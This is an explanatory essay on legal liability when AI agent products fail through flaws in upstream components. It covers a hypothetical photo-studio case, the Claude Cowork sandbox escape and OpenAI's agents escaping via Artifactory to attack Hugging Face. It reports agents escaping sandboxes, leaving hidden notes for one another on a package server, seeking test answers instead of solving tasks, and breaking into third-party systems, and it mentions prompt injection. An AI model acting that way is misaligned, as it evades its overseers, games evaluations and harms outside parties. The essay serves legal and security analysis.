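# Liability for harm when AI agent products inherit flaws from upstream components

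## How an agent product is built and what it means to be liable

An AI agent is software in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. People use agents to write code, fill in forms, sort files and make payments. The vendor, the company that assembles and offers an agent, writes only part of the software that the agent runs on. Suppliers provide the rest as upstream components, such as operating systems, code libraries and servers. A supplier may be a large company or a handful of volunteers.

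Many vendors run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Two cases of agents escaping those limits became public in 2026. Techzine attributed the escape from Anthropic's Claude Cowork to a bug in the Linux kernel combined with a disk that the sandbox shared with the host computer. In the other case, OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in a package server and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both escapes used a flaw in code that the vendor had not written. When such an escape causes harm, a court has to decide who must pay the victim and whether whoever pays can recover some of the cost from others.

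### The layers and their makers

A typical agent product has six layers.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text, code and tool requests that drive the agent | The vendor, if it is an AI lab; otherwise a lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| Agent program | Passes the model's requests to tools, keeps track of the task, asks the user for approval | The vendor, sometimes on an open-source base |
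| Sandbox | Limits the files, programs and networks within the agent's reach | The vendor, out of commercial or open-source parts |
| Operating system | Manages memory, files and permissions; its core is the kernel | Microsoft or Apple; for Linux, a community of volunteers and company employees |
| Package server | Stores ready-made code and hands it out to programs that need it | A commercial supplier or an open-source project |
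| Outside tools | Mail, databases, payment services and the like | Other companies, or the customer |

The package server in the OpenAI incident, for instance, was Artifactory, which Fortune (2026) describes as a product of the company JFrog. The vendor's own settings apply across all the layers and determine which folders the agent may open, which accounts it may use, and what it may do without asking. These decisions are configuration choices, as distinct from bugs, which are mistakes in code.

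*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the big AI labs and Chinese developers used their own. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools. The researchers found documentation of a sandbox for only nine. They read public documents and did not test the agents, so some of the others may well have one. But a victim relying on public documents will often not know what, if anything, isolated the agent from the rest of the computer.

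Control over the layers varies considerably between products. OpenAI makes ChatGPT Agent's model and agent program, and hosts the virtual computer it works on. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers choose the triggers and decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call agents like Breeze a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither side can fully see or control what the other contributed.

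### Two causes of one loss

Suppose a photo studio buys an agent to sort its orders. The agent works in a sandbox and passes image files to a conversion library, which the vendor has licensed from another software company. The library has a bug that lets certain malformed files make it run commands it should refuse. By itself the bug does little damage, because the converter sits inside the sandbox with nothing valuable in reach. To save customers a step at set-up, the vendor has also stored the password to the studio's cloud storage in the converter's settings, which is harmless as long as the converter only converts files. But the agent gets stuck on a corrupted image, happens to trigger the bug, obtains the password and overwrites the storage. The studio loses its order records, and the owner's sister loses the family photographs she kept there.

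The supplier did not know about the password, and the vendor did not know about the bug. Courts usually decide whether a company's conduct caused a loss by asking whether the loss would have happened "but for" that conduct. The agent could not have reached the password without the bug, and it would have found nothing in the converter if the password had not been stored there. The photographs would have survived in either case, so the bug and the configuration choice are both causes, and neither company can clear itself by blaming the other.

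In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a medical malpractice case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a harm can have any number of factual causes, and that a defendant need not be the only one. The court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that no single cause can be the "but for" cause of a harm with several possible causes, and that the jury should have asked instead whether each was a "substantial contributing factor".

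The case also shows that the test excludes negligence that did not cause the harm. The jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose a blockage in the patient's lungs, but that this failure had not caused the patient's later illness and death, so the defendants owed nothing. Similarly, a vendor that keeps no logs of its agent's actions may be careless but not liable, if nobody would have read the logs in time to prevent the harm.

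Liability requires more than factual cause, which the court called "not a high bar". The harm must also be among the risks that made the conduct negligent, a requirement lawyers call legal or proximate cause. The vendor in the example has a weak defense on this point, since the risk of storing a password in a converter is that it will leak. The supplier can at least argue that it had no reason to expect anyone's photographs to depend on its code.

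### Who might pay, and whom

The supplier and the vendor are the most obvious parties who could be liable. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts the agent to use (here, the studio), could also be liable if it connected accounts that it should have kept apart or ignored an update. An individual user could be liable for approving a request they should have refused. If someone planted the malformed file on purpose, that attacker is liable too, but victims can seldom find an attacker, and even less often collect damages from one.

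One company can hold several of these positions. Under the coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, a company that tests its own unreleased system counts as the system's deployer, which fits OpenAI's position in the Hugging Face incident. Under the same rules, coders identify the component that failed before they look for its supplier, because "the product in the headline is not automatically the component". A claimant's lawyer would benefit from following the same order.

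The two victims in the example have different legal positions. The studio can sue the vendor under their contract, but that contract may also cap what it can recover. The sister has no contract with the vendor or the supplier and never agreed to any cap, so she must rely on the general law to sue them. US courts restrict such claims further when the loss is purely financial.

### Four forms of liability

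Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Council of the EU, 2024) counts software as a product and requires a claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. English law does not clearly count software as a product, according to a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. According to Whittaker's summary of the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, an AI system that is purely software is unlikely to count as "goods", so strict liability currently applies to AI only inside physical products such as robots. Whittaker sat on the expert group behind the statement, which does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*,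 2026).

Negligence is a duty to pay for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The parties would argue about the stored password in a claim against the studio's vendor, and about whether reasonable testing would have found the bug in a claim against the supplier.

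Contractual liability arises from a broken promise. The claimant must prove the contract, the breach and the resulting loss. Whittaker reports that contract will generally be the main basis for dividing liability among the companies in an AI supply chain, and that the parties may share out or limit the risk as they see fit.

Regulatory penalties work differently because a public authority brings the case. It must prove that the company broke a rule, but it usually does not have to show that anyone suffered a loss. The fine normally goes to the state, so the victim may receive nothing even when the fine is large.

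### Collecting the money and passing on the cost

Suppose a court values the sister's loss at €10,000 and holds the vendor 70% responsible and the supplier 30%. If each owes only its own share, she must pursue both, and if the supplier has gone bankrupt, she gets only €7,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole €10,000 from either company. The EU directive requires this rule when several companies are liable under it for the same damage, and specifically mentions defective components inside larger products.

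A vendor that has paid the full €10,000 can then claim €3,000 from the supplier. This is its right of recourse, which English lawyers call contribution. The law firm Shoosmiths gives an example from the UK statement in which a hospital trust buys a diagnostic AI tool and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, but after paying the patient it can seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

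Joint and several liability moves the risk of an insolvent or untraceable party from the victim to the other defendants. A vendor held liable can recover from a supplier only what the supplier can pay and their contract allows. Open-source licences typically disclaim all liability, and a volunteer project may have no money anyway. A vendor that builds on such code will often bear the whole loss, whatever share of the fault a court would assign to the bug.

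### How far responsibility is spread

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the number of organisations involved. Starting from 36 model developers, the researchers collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted business relationships between about 9,700 organisations and other actors. After they excluded those that rarely appeared, 4,520 remained. They name fragmented liability as a reason for drawing the map, but they did not measure it. The map follows models, data, chips, money and staff, and is densest around the large model developers. Press releases about AI seldom mention the maintainers of a kernel or a conversion library, so the figures probably understate how many organisations are involved in the harms discussed here.

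Knowledge of the risks is divided among different parties, just as ownership is. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know how they will use the models but not where the weaknesses are. Companies keep what they know about risks confidential, or do not realise that they have created one. Some risks arise only when technologies from different companies interact, as the bug and the password did in the studio.

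Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, connect AI supply chains with an older worry about "many hands", where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold anyone responsible. In their account, AI supply chains grew without any shared plan, and the resulting assumption that nobody has much responsibility benefits the most powerful participants. (By "recourse" they mean stopping a harm, not recovering money from a fellow defendant.) *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, who often lack the practical control to do it.

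Liability could follow control. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the law can hold whoever controls a layer responsible for its failure, and a downstream company should not have to answer for layers it cannot control merely because a document names it as the system's owner. This works well when one layer fails alone, but less well when flaws in two layers combine, because the supplier controlled the bug, the vendor controlled the password, and the loss required both. The best reply is probably that the vendor controls the combination, since it picks the components and the settings. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, would keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold others to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They are writing about regulators' demands, though,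 and a victim who needs compensation may not want to wait while responsibility is divided among several companies.

### What an agent changes

Most of this would apply to any software built from other people's components. A dormant security bug in ordinary software usually does no harm until a person finds and exploits it, but an agent can find the bug itself. The user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, which Reed and colleagues call "solution autonomy", and that may include getting around the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models themselves found and exploited the flaw in the package server, which was a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to the supplier, with no existing fix).

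Researchers have shown that agents can find such bugs in the components that sandboxes depend on. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Windows drivers and XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. The agent system in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) found 39 zero-days in Windows, eight of them in kernel drivers, and earned its makers $203,000 in rewards. In both projects, security researchers had set the agents to look for bugs, and OpenAI's models were being tested on their hacking ability. It is less certain how often an agent would do the same during office work. But the second study also found that general-purpose agents already on the market came close to specialised ones at spotting vulnerabilities, although they struggled to confirm them without extra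 tools.

The absence of an attacker matters a great deal for liability. Under English law as Whittaker summarises it, developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless it was obviously dangerous, but they are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Each published discovery of this kind will make it harder for a vendor to call an escape unforeseeable.

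An agent's persistence also complicates the "but for" test. The supplier of the conversion library might argue that the agent would have found another way out that night, so the photographs would have been lost even without the library's bug. The court in *Doull v. Foster* discussed a similar case, in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the "but for" test, so the law makes an exception to keep those responsible from all escaping liability. But the exception is for causes operating at the same time, and a bug that the agent never found was not operating. A judge would probably dismiss a second way out that existed only in theory. The supplier would have a better case if the logs showed that the agent was already halfway through one. English courts are more flexible, and may ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the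 damage even if its conduct was not by itself a "but for" cause.

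## Claude Cowork: a Linux kernel bug and a shared disk

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. The user picks a folder, and the agent reads, writes and runs code there. On 23 July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI announced that the agent could leave its sandbox on a Mac and read or change files across the user's whole account. As in the photo studio example, the escape, which the firm named SharedRoot, required both a bug in someone else's code and a configuration choice by the vendor.

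### What the researchers found

Cowork's local mode runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, Linux. Antipov (2026) explains in *Дайте ИИ одну папку, и он заберёт весь ваш компьютер* that Cowork gave this machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, not just the folder the user had picked, and relied on Linux to block everyone except the virtual machine's administrator. A bug in the Linux kernel, catalogued as CVE-2026-46331, allowed an ordinary program to gain administrator rights. The agent could then open anything that the logged-in user could open, including login details for cloud services.

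The Linux kernel project rated the bug's severity 7.8 out of 10, while the software company Red Hat rated it 6.7. *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, attributes the gap to different assumptions about what an attacker needs beforehand. SharedRoot has no catalogue entry of its own, so both scores cover only the kernel bug and not the shared disk, which SOCRadar considers the most consequential part of the design.

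Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI described the test in a comment that appears in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The team connected a folder to a new session, sent one short message and watched the agent escape the virtual machine without a permission prompt. The researchers wanted the agent to escape, so their test shows that it could, but not how often it would during ordinary work. But a user would not have to ask for an escape. Instructions hidden in a document, a technique called prompt injection, might be enough to cause one.

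Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users were running local sessions before Anthropic changed the default. Accomplish also makes an open-source desktop agent that competes with Cowork and likewise promises users that they decide which folders it can access. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the estimate, but it matters less for the technical finding, because the researchers published their demonstration and others can check it.

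Nobody has reported a loss. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of the escape beyond the researchers' test on their own Mac. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the case as a realised incident, but the classification is AI-generated and names no victim. A claim for compensation over SharedRoot would probably fail today for lack of damage.

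The absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* states that Cowork's activity does not appear in audit logs and that a company's security software cannot see inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export some event data another way, but most individuals will not have set that up. A user whose cloud password leaked through Cowork might never learn how it happened.

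### Anthropic's response

Accomplish AI told Anthropic about the escape before going public. According to the researchers, Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label for reports that companies find useful but do not intend to treat as vulnerabilities. It issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids the local escape route. However, The Next Web reports that people who choose local mode remain exposed unless they tighten the settings.

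The press coverage quotes no statement from Anthropic about SharedRoot. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes the closest thing to an explanation, which is Anthropic's reply to an earlier report of a different escape, on Windows. The security firm Armadin reported that escape to Anthropic on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that the escape did not qualify because the attacker would already have to be running code on the victim's computer.

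That argument is reasonable, since someone who can already run programs on a computer may gain little from breaking into a virtual machine on it. But it does not apply to SharedRoot, which started inside the virtual machine, where the agent's job is to run code. Not everyone in the security industry follows the same rule, either. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* shows that another flaw in Cowork's virtual machine received a catalogue number even though it also required an attacker with code on the Mac.

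### Who controlled what

The kernel developers controlled the code that contained the bug, and they published a fix in mid-June. They did not control what Anthropic relied on the kernel's permissions to protect.

Anthropic decided to share the whole disk. It also controlled how quickly the patch reached users, because the virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, which an update to the Mac does not replace. The decision to share the whole disk probably matters more. If Cowork had shared only the folder the user picked, the same bug would have exposed only that folder. A patch fixes one bug but leaves the shared disk exposed to the next kernel bug that grants administrator rights. Another such bug would not be surprising, given how many researchers' agents are now finding.

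Users could choose whether to run Cowork locally, but they had much less of a choice before July. Techzine reports that the local virtual machine is "no longer the default configuration", so earlier users were running the product as it came. Anthropic could argue that anyone who has switched back to local mode since then accepted the risk. That argument might succeed against a company whose IT department had read about SharedRoot. It is much less convincing against an office worker, who would have to adjust the permissions of a Linux system to be safe.

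Anthropic made much the same point about these users before the disclosure. Its *How we contain Claude across products* says that a non-technical worker should not have to judge technical commands, and that such users need a boundary that is "absolute and always-on".

### Whose boundary counts

A vendor can reasonably say that it must choose which barriers to guarantee. Every product contains extra precautions that reduce risk without eliminating it. If each became a promise, vendors would have a reason to add fewer of them, or at least not to disclose them. Closing a report as "informative" is also mainly a decision about engineers' time, and a court should not read it as a judgment about whether the product was safe. Anthropic could add that the bug was in Linux and that the Linux maintainers had already fixed it.

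Anthropic's statements to its users weaken this argument. The engineers' article says that in the first version of Cowork, "nothing else on the host is visible" apart from the user's chosen folder and a settings folder. It adds that the design should confine any damage by a misbehaving Claude to the chosen folder, at least until the user connects other services. If Accomplish AI is right about the shared disk, the first statement was not true of the version it tested. Ordinary customers had the same impression of Cowork. 9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, gain full access to all files* lists two protections that Anthropic offered, the virtual machine and per-folder permissions, and the researchers got past both.

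The article would also make it difficult for Anthropic to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. Its engineers describe six isolation mechanisms, two of which were supposed to hold even if the agent gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine, so they had evidently considered that possibility. They also report that Claude models had already escaped a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task. Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that in January, after researchers showed that a malicious document could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker, Anthropic was already preparing updates to restrict the virtual machine's file access.

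Using a company's candour against it is somewhat uncomfortable, and lawyers may well advise the next vendor to publish less. But otherwise a vendor could advertise isolation to its customers and then disown that claim when a researcher breaks through it.

The most sensible position is probably that a vendor may define its boundary as narrowly as it likes for its bug-reporting programme, but owes users the boundary it has led them to expect. The EU's product liability rules take a similar approach, judging a product by the safety people are entitled to expect. Anthropic could have been in a much stronger position if it had told users to assume that, in local mode, the agent can reach everything in their account. Some users would have accepted that, and others would have moved their files or waited for the cloud version.

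Users can adjust their expectations only if they hear about failures, and they often don't. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic fixed two flaws in the network sandbox of its programming agent, Claude Code, without assigning a catalogue number or issuing a public notice. One of the flaws could have let an attacker send passwords and private source code to any server on the internet.

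### Before and after the fix

MITRE's *CVE-2026-46331* (2026), the official catalogue entry for the kernel bug, appeared on 16 June, 37 days before Accomplish AI went public, and already describes the bug as resolved. TechRadar and SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* are therefore both wrong to call it a zero-day, a label that would help Anthropic.

If a user had lost files through this escape on 1 June, the case against Anthropic would rest on the shared disk alone. Anthropic could say that many other companies rely on the same kernel, and that its engineers report that mature, widely used components had held up in their products while their own custom parts had failed. The user would reply that a careful vendor plans for kernel bugs, and that sharing one folder would have been enough. Anthropic may have had a practical reason for sharing the whole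 disk, such as letting users add folders mid-session, and a court would weigh that convenience against the risk. Even so, the user would have a reasonable case, because Anthropic could have decided against sharing the whole disk without knowing about this particular bug.

The case against Anthropic would be stronger for a loss in July. Anthropic would still have some excuse for the first days after the fix, because the catalogue entry describes a memory error in technical terms. The warning that programs could use the error to gain administrator rights came only on 26 June, according to Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, and the 7.8 score followed two days later. From then on, any vendor that shipped its own copy of the kernel had good reason to patch it quickly. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, and SOCRadar notes that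 demonstration code for the kernel bug is publicly available. Users whose vendor has not yet shipped the fix can therefore be in more danger than they were before it was published.

Anthropic might answer that a fix in the main Linux code takes time to reach the versions companies use. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, still listed several of its kernels as vulnerable or awaiting a fix on 21 July, and Cowork's virtual machine runs Ubuntu, at least on Windows. This is a fair point about the patch, and negligence law sets no fixed deadline for shipping one. But the delay does not excuse the shared disk, because Anthropic could have shared less of it without waiting for anyone else. Ubuntu had also published temporary mitigations.

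The researchers' report weakened Anthropic's legal position. They used a bug that became public on 16 June, so a fix probably already existed when Anthropic received the report. Anthropic then knew about the specific combination of bug and disk, and leaving local mode unchanged became a deliberate decision. This would be the strongest part of a negligence claim by anyone who lost files in local mode afterwards. Moving most users to the cloud would count in Anthropic's favour, but it would do little for those still using local mode, particularly if nobody had warned them. In the EU, a missing security update can itself make a manufacturer liable.

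The kernel developers' bug would still be a "but for" cause of a loss in August, but it is hard to see what else they could have done for a Cowork user after publishing the fix. The longer a vendor waits to ship a patch, the larger its share of the responsibility and the less it can expect to recover from the supplier.

### The Pillar findings

Three days before the Cowork disclosure, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published seven findings by the company Pillar Security. They concerned four programming agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that it had permission to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox later read the file and ran what was in it. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, the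 researchers see this as a problem of trust rather than a classic sandbox escape. (Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, so it has an interest in people taking them seriously.)

For liability, the main difference from Cowork is that the outside programs were often working as intended. One finding involved Docker Desktop, a common tool for running software in isolated containers, which by design accepts powerful commands from other programs on the same computer. A vendor that lets its agent send such commands cannot easily blame a supplier's bug, and may have to pay any damages alone.

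The vendors reacted quite differently to these reports and to those about Cowork:

| Finding | Vendor's view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork on a Mac (Accomplish AI) | "Informative" | No direct fix; cloud mode by default |
| Cowork on Windows (Armadin) | Does not qualify as a security issue | Still in dispute when Armadin published |
| Codex: a command wrongly treated as safe (Pillar) | High-severity bug | Patch and a reward |
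| Cursor: a settings file that could run commands (Pillar) | Vulnerability | Patch and a catalogue number |
| Antigravity: two findings (Pillar) | Valid, but difficult to exploit | Lower severity rating |

Google did not patch the two Antigravity vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It downgraded them because a developer would first have to fall for a trick or trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar answers that developers work with other people's projects all the time. Google and Pillar agreed that the vulnerabilities were real but disagreed about how much they mattered, whereas Anthropic told Armadin that there was no security issue to fix.

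None of these labels would bind a court. The difficulty of an attack affects how much care a vendor must take, so Google's reason would carry some weight in a negligence case. But Google has also put on record that it knew about a valid vulnerability, which a claimant could use if somebody later exploited it. The patches for Codex and Cursor could also help a claimant, as evidence that other vendors considered such problems worth fixing and were able to fix them.

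## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a flaw in a package server

Unlike the Cowork escape, OpenAI's escape had a known victim, Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI has since published a technical report that dates most of the steps, so we can say fairly precisely what each company controlled and when its staff knew of a problem. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, so its statements about what managers did not realise deserve some caution, but the admissions that damage the company are probably reliable.

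The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test on agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI hosted on its own systems. Many of the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find those answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards, did a smaller share.

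### From the first signs to the alarm

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes on the server | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and saw forbidden internet access |
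| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory through another flaw | Nobody noticed until 5 July |
| 27 June | The run continued | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
| 5–6 July | Early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed | Staff removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog |
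| 7 July | The agents returned to work | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a separate flaw | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's log records an agent writing a file to Artifactory as early as 20 April, but the first staff observation the company describes came in late May.

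The alert of 27 June is particularly important for liability because responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, and the test went on. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance. That may well be true, but it would not help OpenAI much in court, because what employees learn in doing their jobs usually counts as the company's knowledge.

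OpenAI's eventual discovery began with an attack on its own systems rather than any sign of trouble at Hugging Face. Two days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face might have identified the culprit anyway, since it had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. Many victims of an escaped agent would have no such clue and so would not know whom to sue.

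### The settings and the reasons for them

OpenAI let the agents reach a package server that could itself contact the internet. This was partly for security, since the agents could get the software packages they needed without contacting public registries directly. It also made installation more reliable. But containing the agents now depended partly on the server, and any flaw that let a user choose where it connected would give the agents a way out of the sandbox.

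Many of the agents also used the same credential for this server. OpenAI says they needed one to fetch packages, which explains why they had a credential but not why they shared it or could write files with it. OpenAI at one point calls it a reader credential, whereas JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a company blog post, refers to "an upload credential left behind". The original message board required only this credential and no bug in Artifactory, so it would be difficult to blame JFrog for the board.

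The credential's contribution to the harm at Hugging Face is less clear. OpenAI had removed it from new work by 6 July, and the agents then found another way to leave notes. To pass the "but for" test, a claimant might have to argue that the research model had picked up the habit before then. This argument has some support, because OpenAI acknowledges that it trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet existed, and that training rewarded similar behaviour.

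The third choice was to switch off safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, including filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable, and the filters would have blocked the test. A court would probably accept this reason for switching off the filters. The decision to switch off other safeguards is harder to judge, because OpenAI later found that its standard instructions and agent software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though they might also have lowered the models' test scores.

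Monitoring would not have interfered with the test. OpenAI already had systems that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mainly on internal coding work. According to OpenAI, its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In saying so, OpenAI comes close to conceding "but for" causation. US courts generally do not let claimants use improvements made after an accident to prove carelessness, so Hugging Face would need other evidence that monitoring was a reasonable precaution in June. OpenAI's earlier use of such systems on coding work would be good evidence to start with.

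The design of the test also made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and the ExploitGym paper had said that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, again to find the models' limits, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in.

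### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the intruder. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It was still investigating whether the intruder had accessed customers' data.

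OpenAI's later account is more detailed and describes a somewhat more serious attack. The company's agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. Fortune reports that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed.

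In these accounts, neither company gives a figure for the loss. Much of it was probably staff time, forensic work and rebuilding, which would make a negligence claim harder because US courts restrict such claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face would therefore want to argue that the agents also interfered with its property by taking over its servers.

The agents used other people's systems along the way, including an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at a service that OpenAI does not name. Their owners may have had no dealings with OpenAI. Hugging Face, by contrast, had OpenAI as a customer and may have terms of service to rely on.

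### JFrog's flaws and fixes

JFrog published 13 Artifactory vulnerabilities on 27 July, three of which it had already fixed in older versions, and another 25 on 12 August. Its advisories do not identify which ones OpenAI's agents used. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the July release notes.

JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists the dates of the fixes. On 15 July JFrog released a fix for what appears to be the flaw that OpenAI had reported on 6 July. It fixed nine more flaws on 27 July and about twenty on 12 August. One of the August fixes addressed a flaw that agents had begun exploiting against OpenAI's own systems on 9 July. JFrog updates its cloud service itself, but OpenAI ran its own copy, so it had to install each fix.

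JFrog's blog post warns that a supplier who leaves a reported zero-day unfixed for weeks greatly helps attackers. It also says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. This claim is hard to reconcile with the public dates, unless JFrog supplied private patches or counted from an event after the June takeover.

However, JFrog's speed probably made no difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI had already blocked the flaw it had reported, and the agents got out on 8 July through another that was still unknown. A claim against JFrog would therefore have to rest on the existence of the flaws.

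A claimant could argue that a supplier whose software had so many vulnerabilities cannot have been testing it properly. JFrog could reply that the events behind the breach took 3 million hours of graphics processor time, far more than a supplier could reasonably use for testing. But that figure, which comes from JFrog, covers the whole chain of events, not the search for any single flaw. Researchers' agents have also found many bugs in the Linux kernel and Windows, so the number of vulnerabilities may be due as much to new search methods as to carelessness by JFrog. Under strict liability, the question would instead be whether the server was defective.

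JFrog may have a better defence if OpenAI had turned on Anonymous Access, a setting that lets people use the server without logging in. JFrog could then argue that most of the responsibility lay with its customer, because the setting is off by default and JFrog recommends against it for production use. According to JFrog's release notes, the flaws fixed in July could combine into a critical attack if the setting was on. OpenAI does not say whether it had turned the setting on, but its timeline mentions agents obtaining anonymous access tokens on 9 July, and parts of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in.

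That defence has a weakness, because JFrog also disclosed a flaw through which some versions could issue an anonymous token even with Anonymous Access off. On 28 August, it also fixed a critical flaw that could let an outsider with network access become an administrator under the default configuration. Neither company has linked that second flaw to the incident.

### Hugging Face's own weaknesses

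The first break-in at Hugging Face relied on two flaws in how the company processed datasets, which it has since fixed. The agents also used credentials that people had left exposed online. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. Users had presumably published them by mistake, but a platform can search its public files for credentials and cancel them.

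In most US states, a court can reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was careless too. OpenAI could point out that credentials were exposed and that the attack spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this did not happen reliably before.

Any reduction should probably be modest. Hugging Face's business requires it to accept files from strangers, and it caught the intrusion within days. OpenAI had missed or underestimated weeks of activity on a server it ran itself. The user who lost the private file could reasonably make a claim against both companies.

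### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI can argue that nobody could have predicted an attack through an unknown flaw. Once it understood that agents had taken over Artifactory, it did much of what a careful company would do. It shut the server down, blocked the known flaw and told the supplier the next day. The agents' first attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, so the repairs seemed to be working. OpenAI also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, which means it had no earlier disaster to learn from.

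But negligence generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact bug. By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, use Artifactory to get at other systems, and take control of Artifactory itself. OpenAI then resumed the tests while the agents could still reach a server running the same product. The agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

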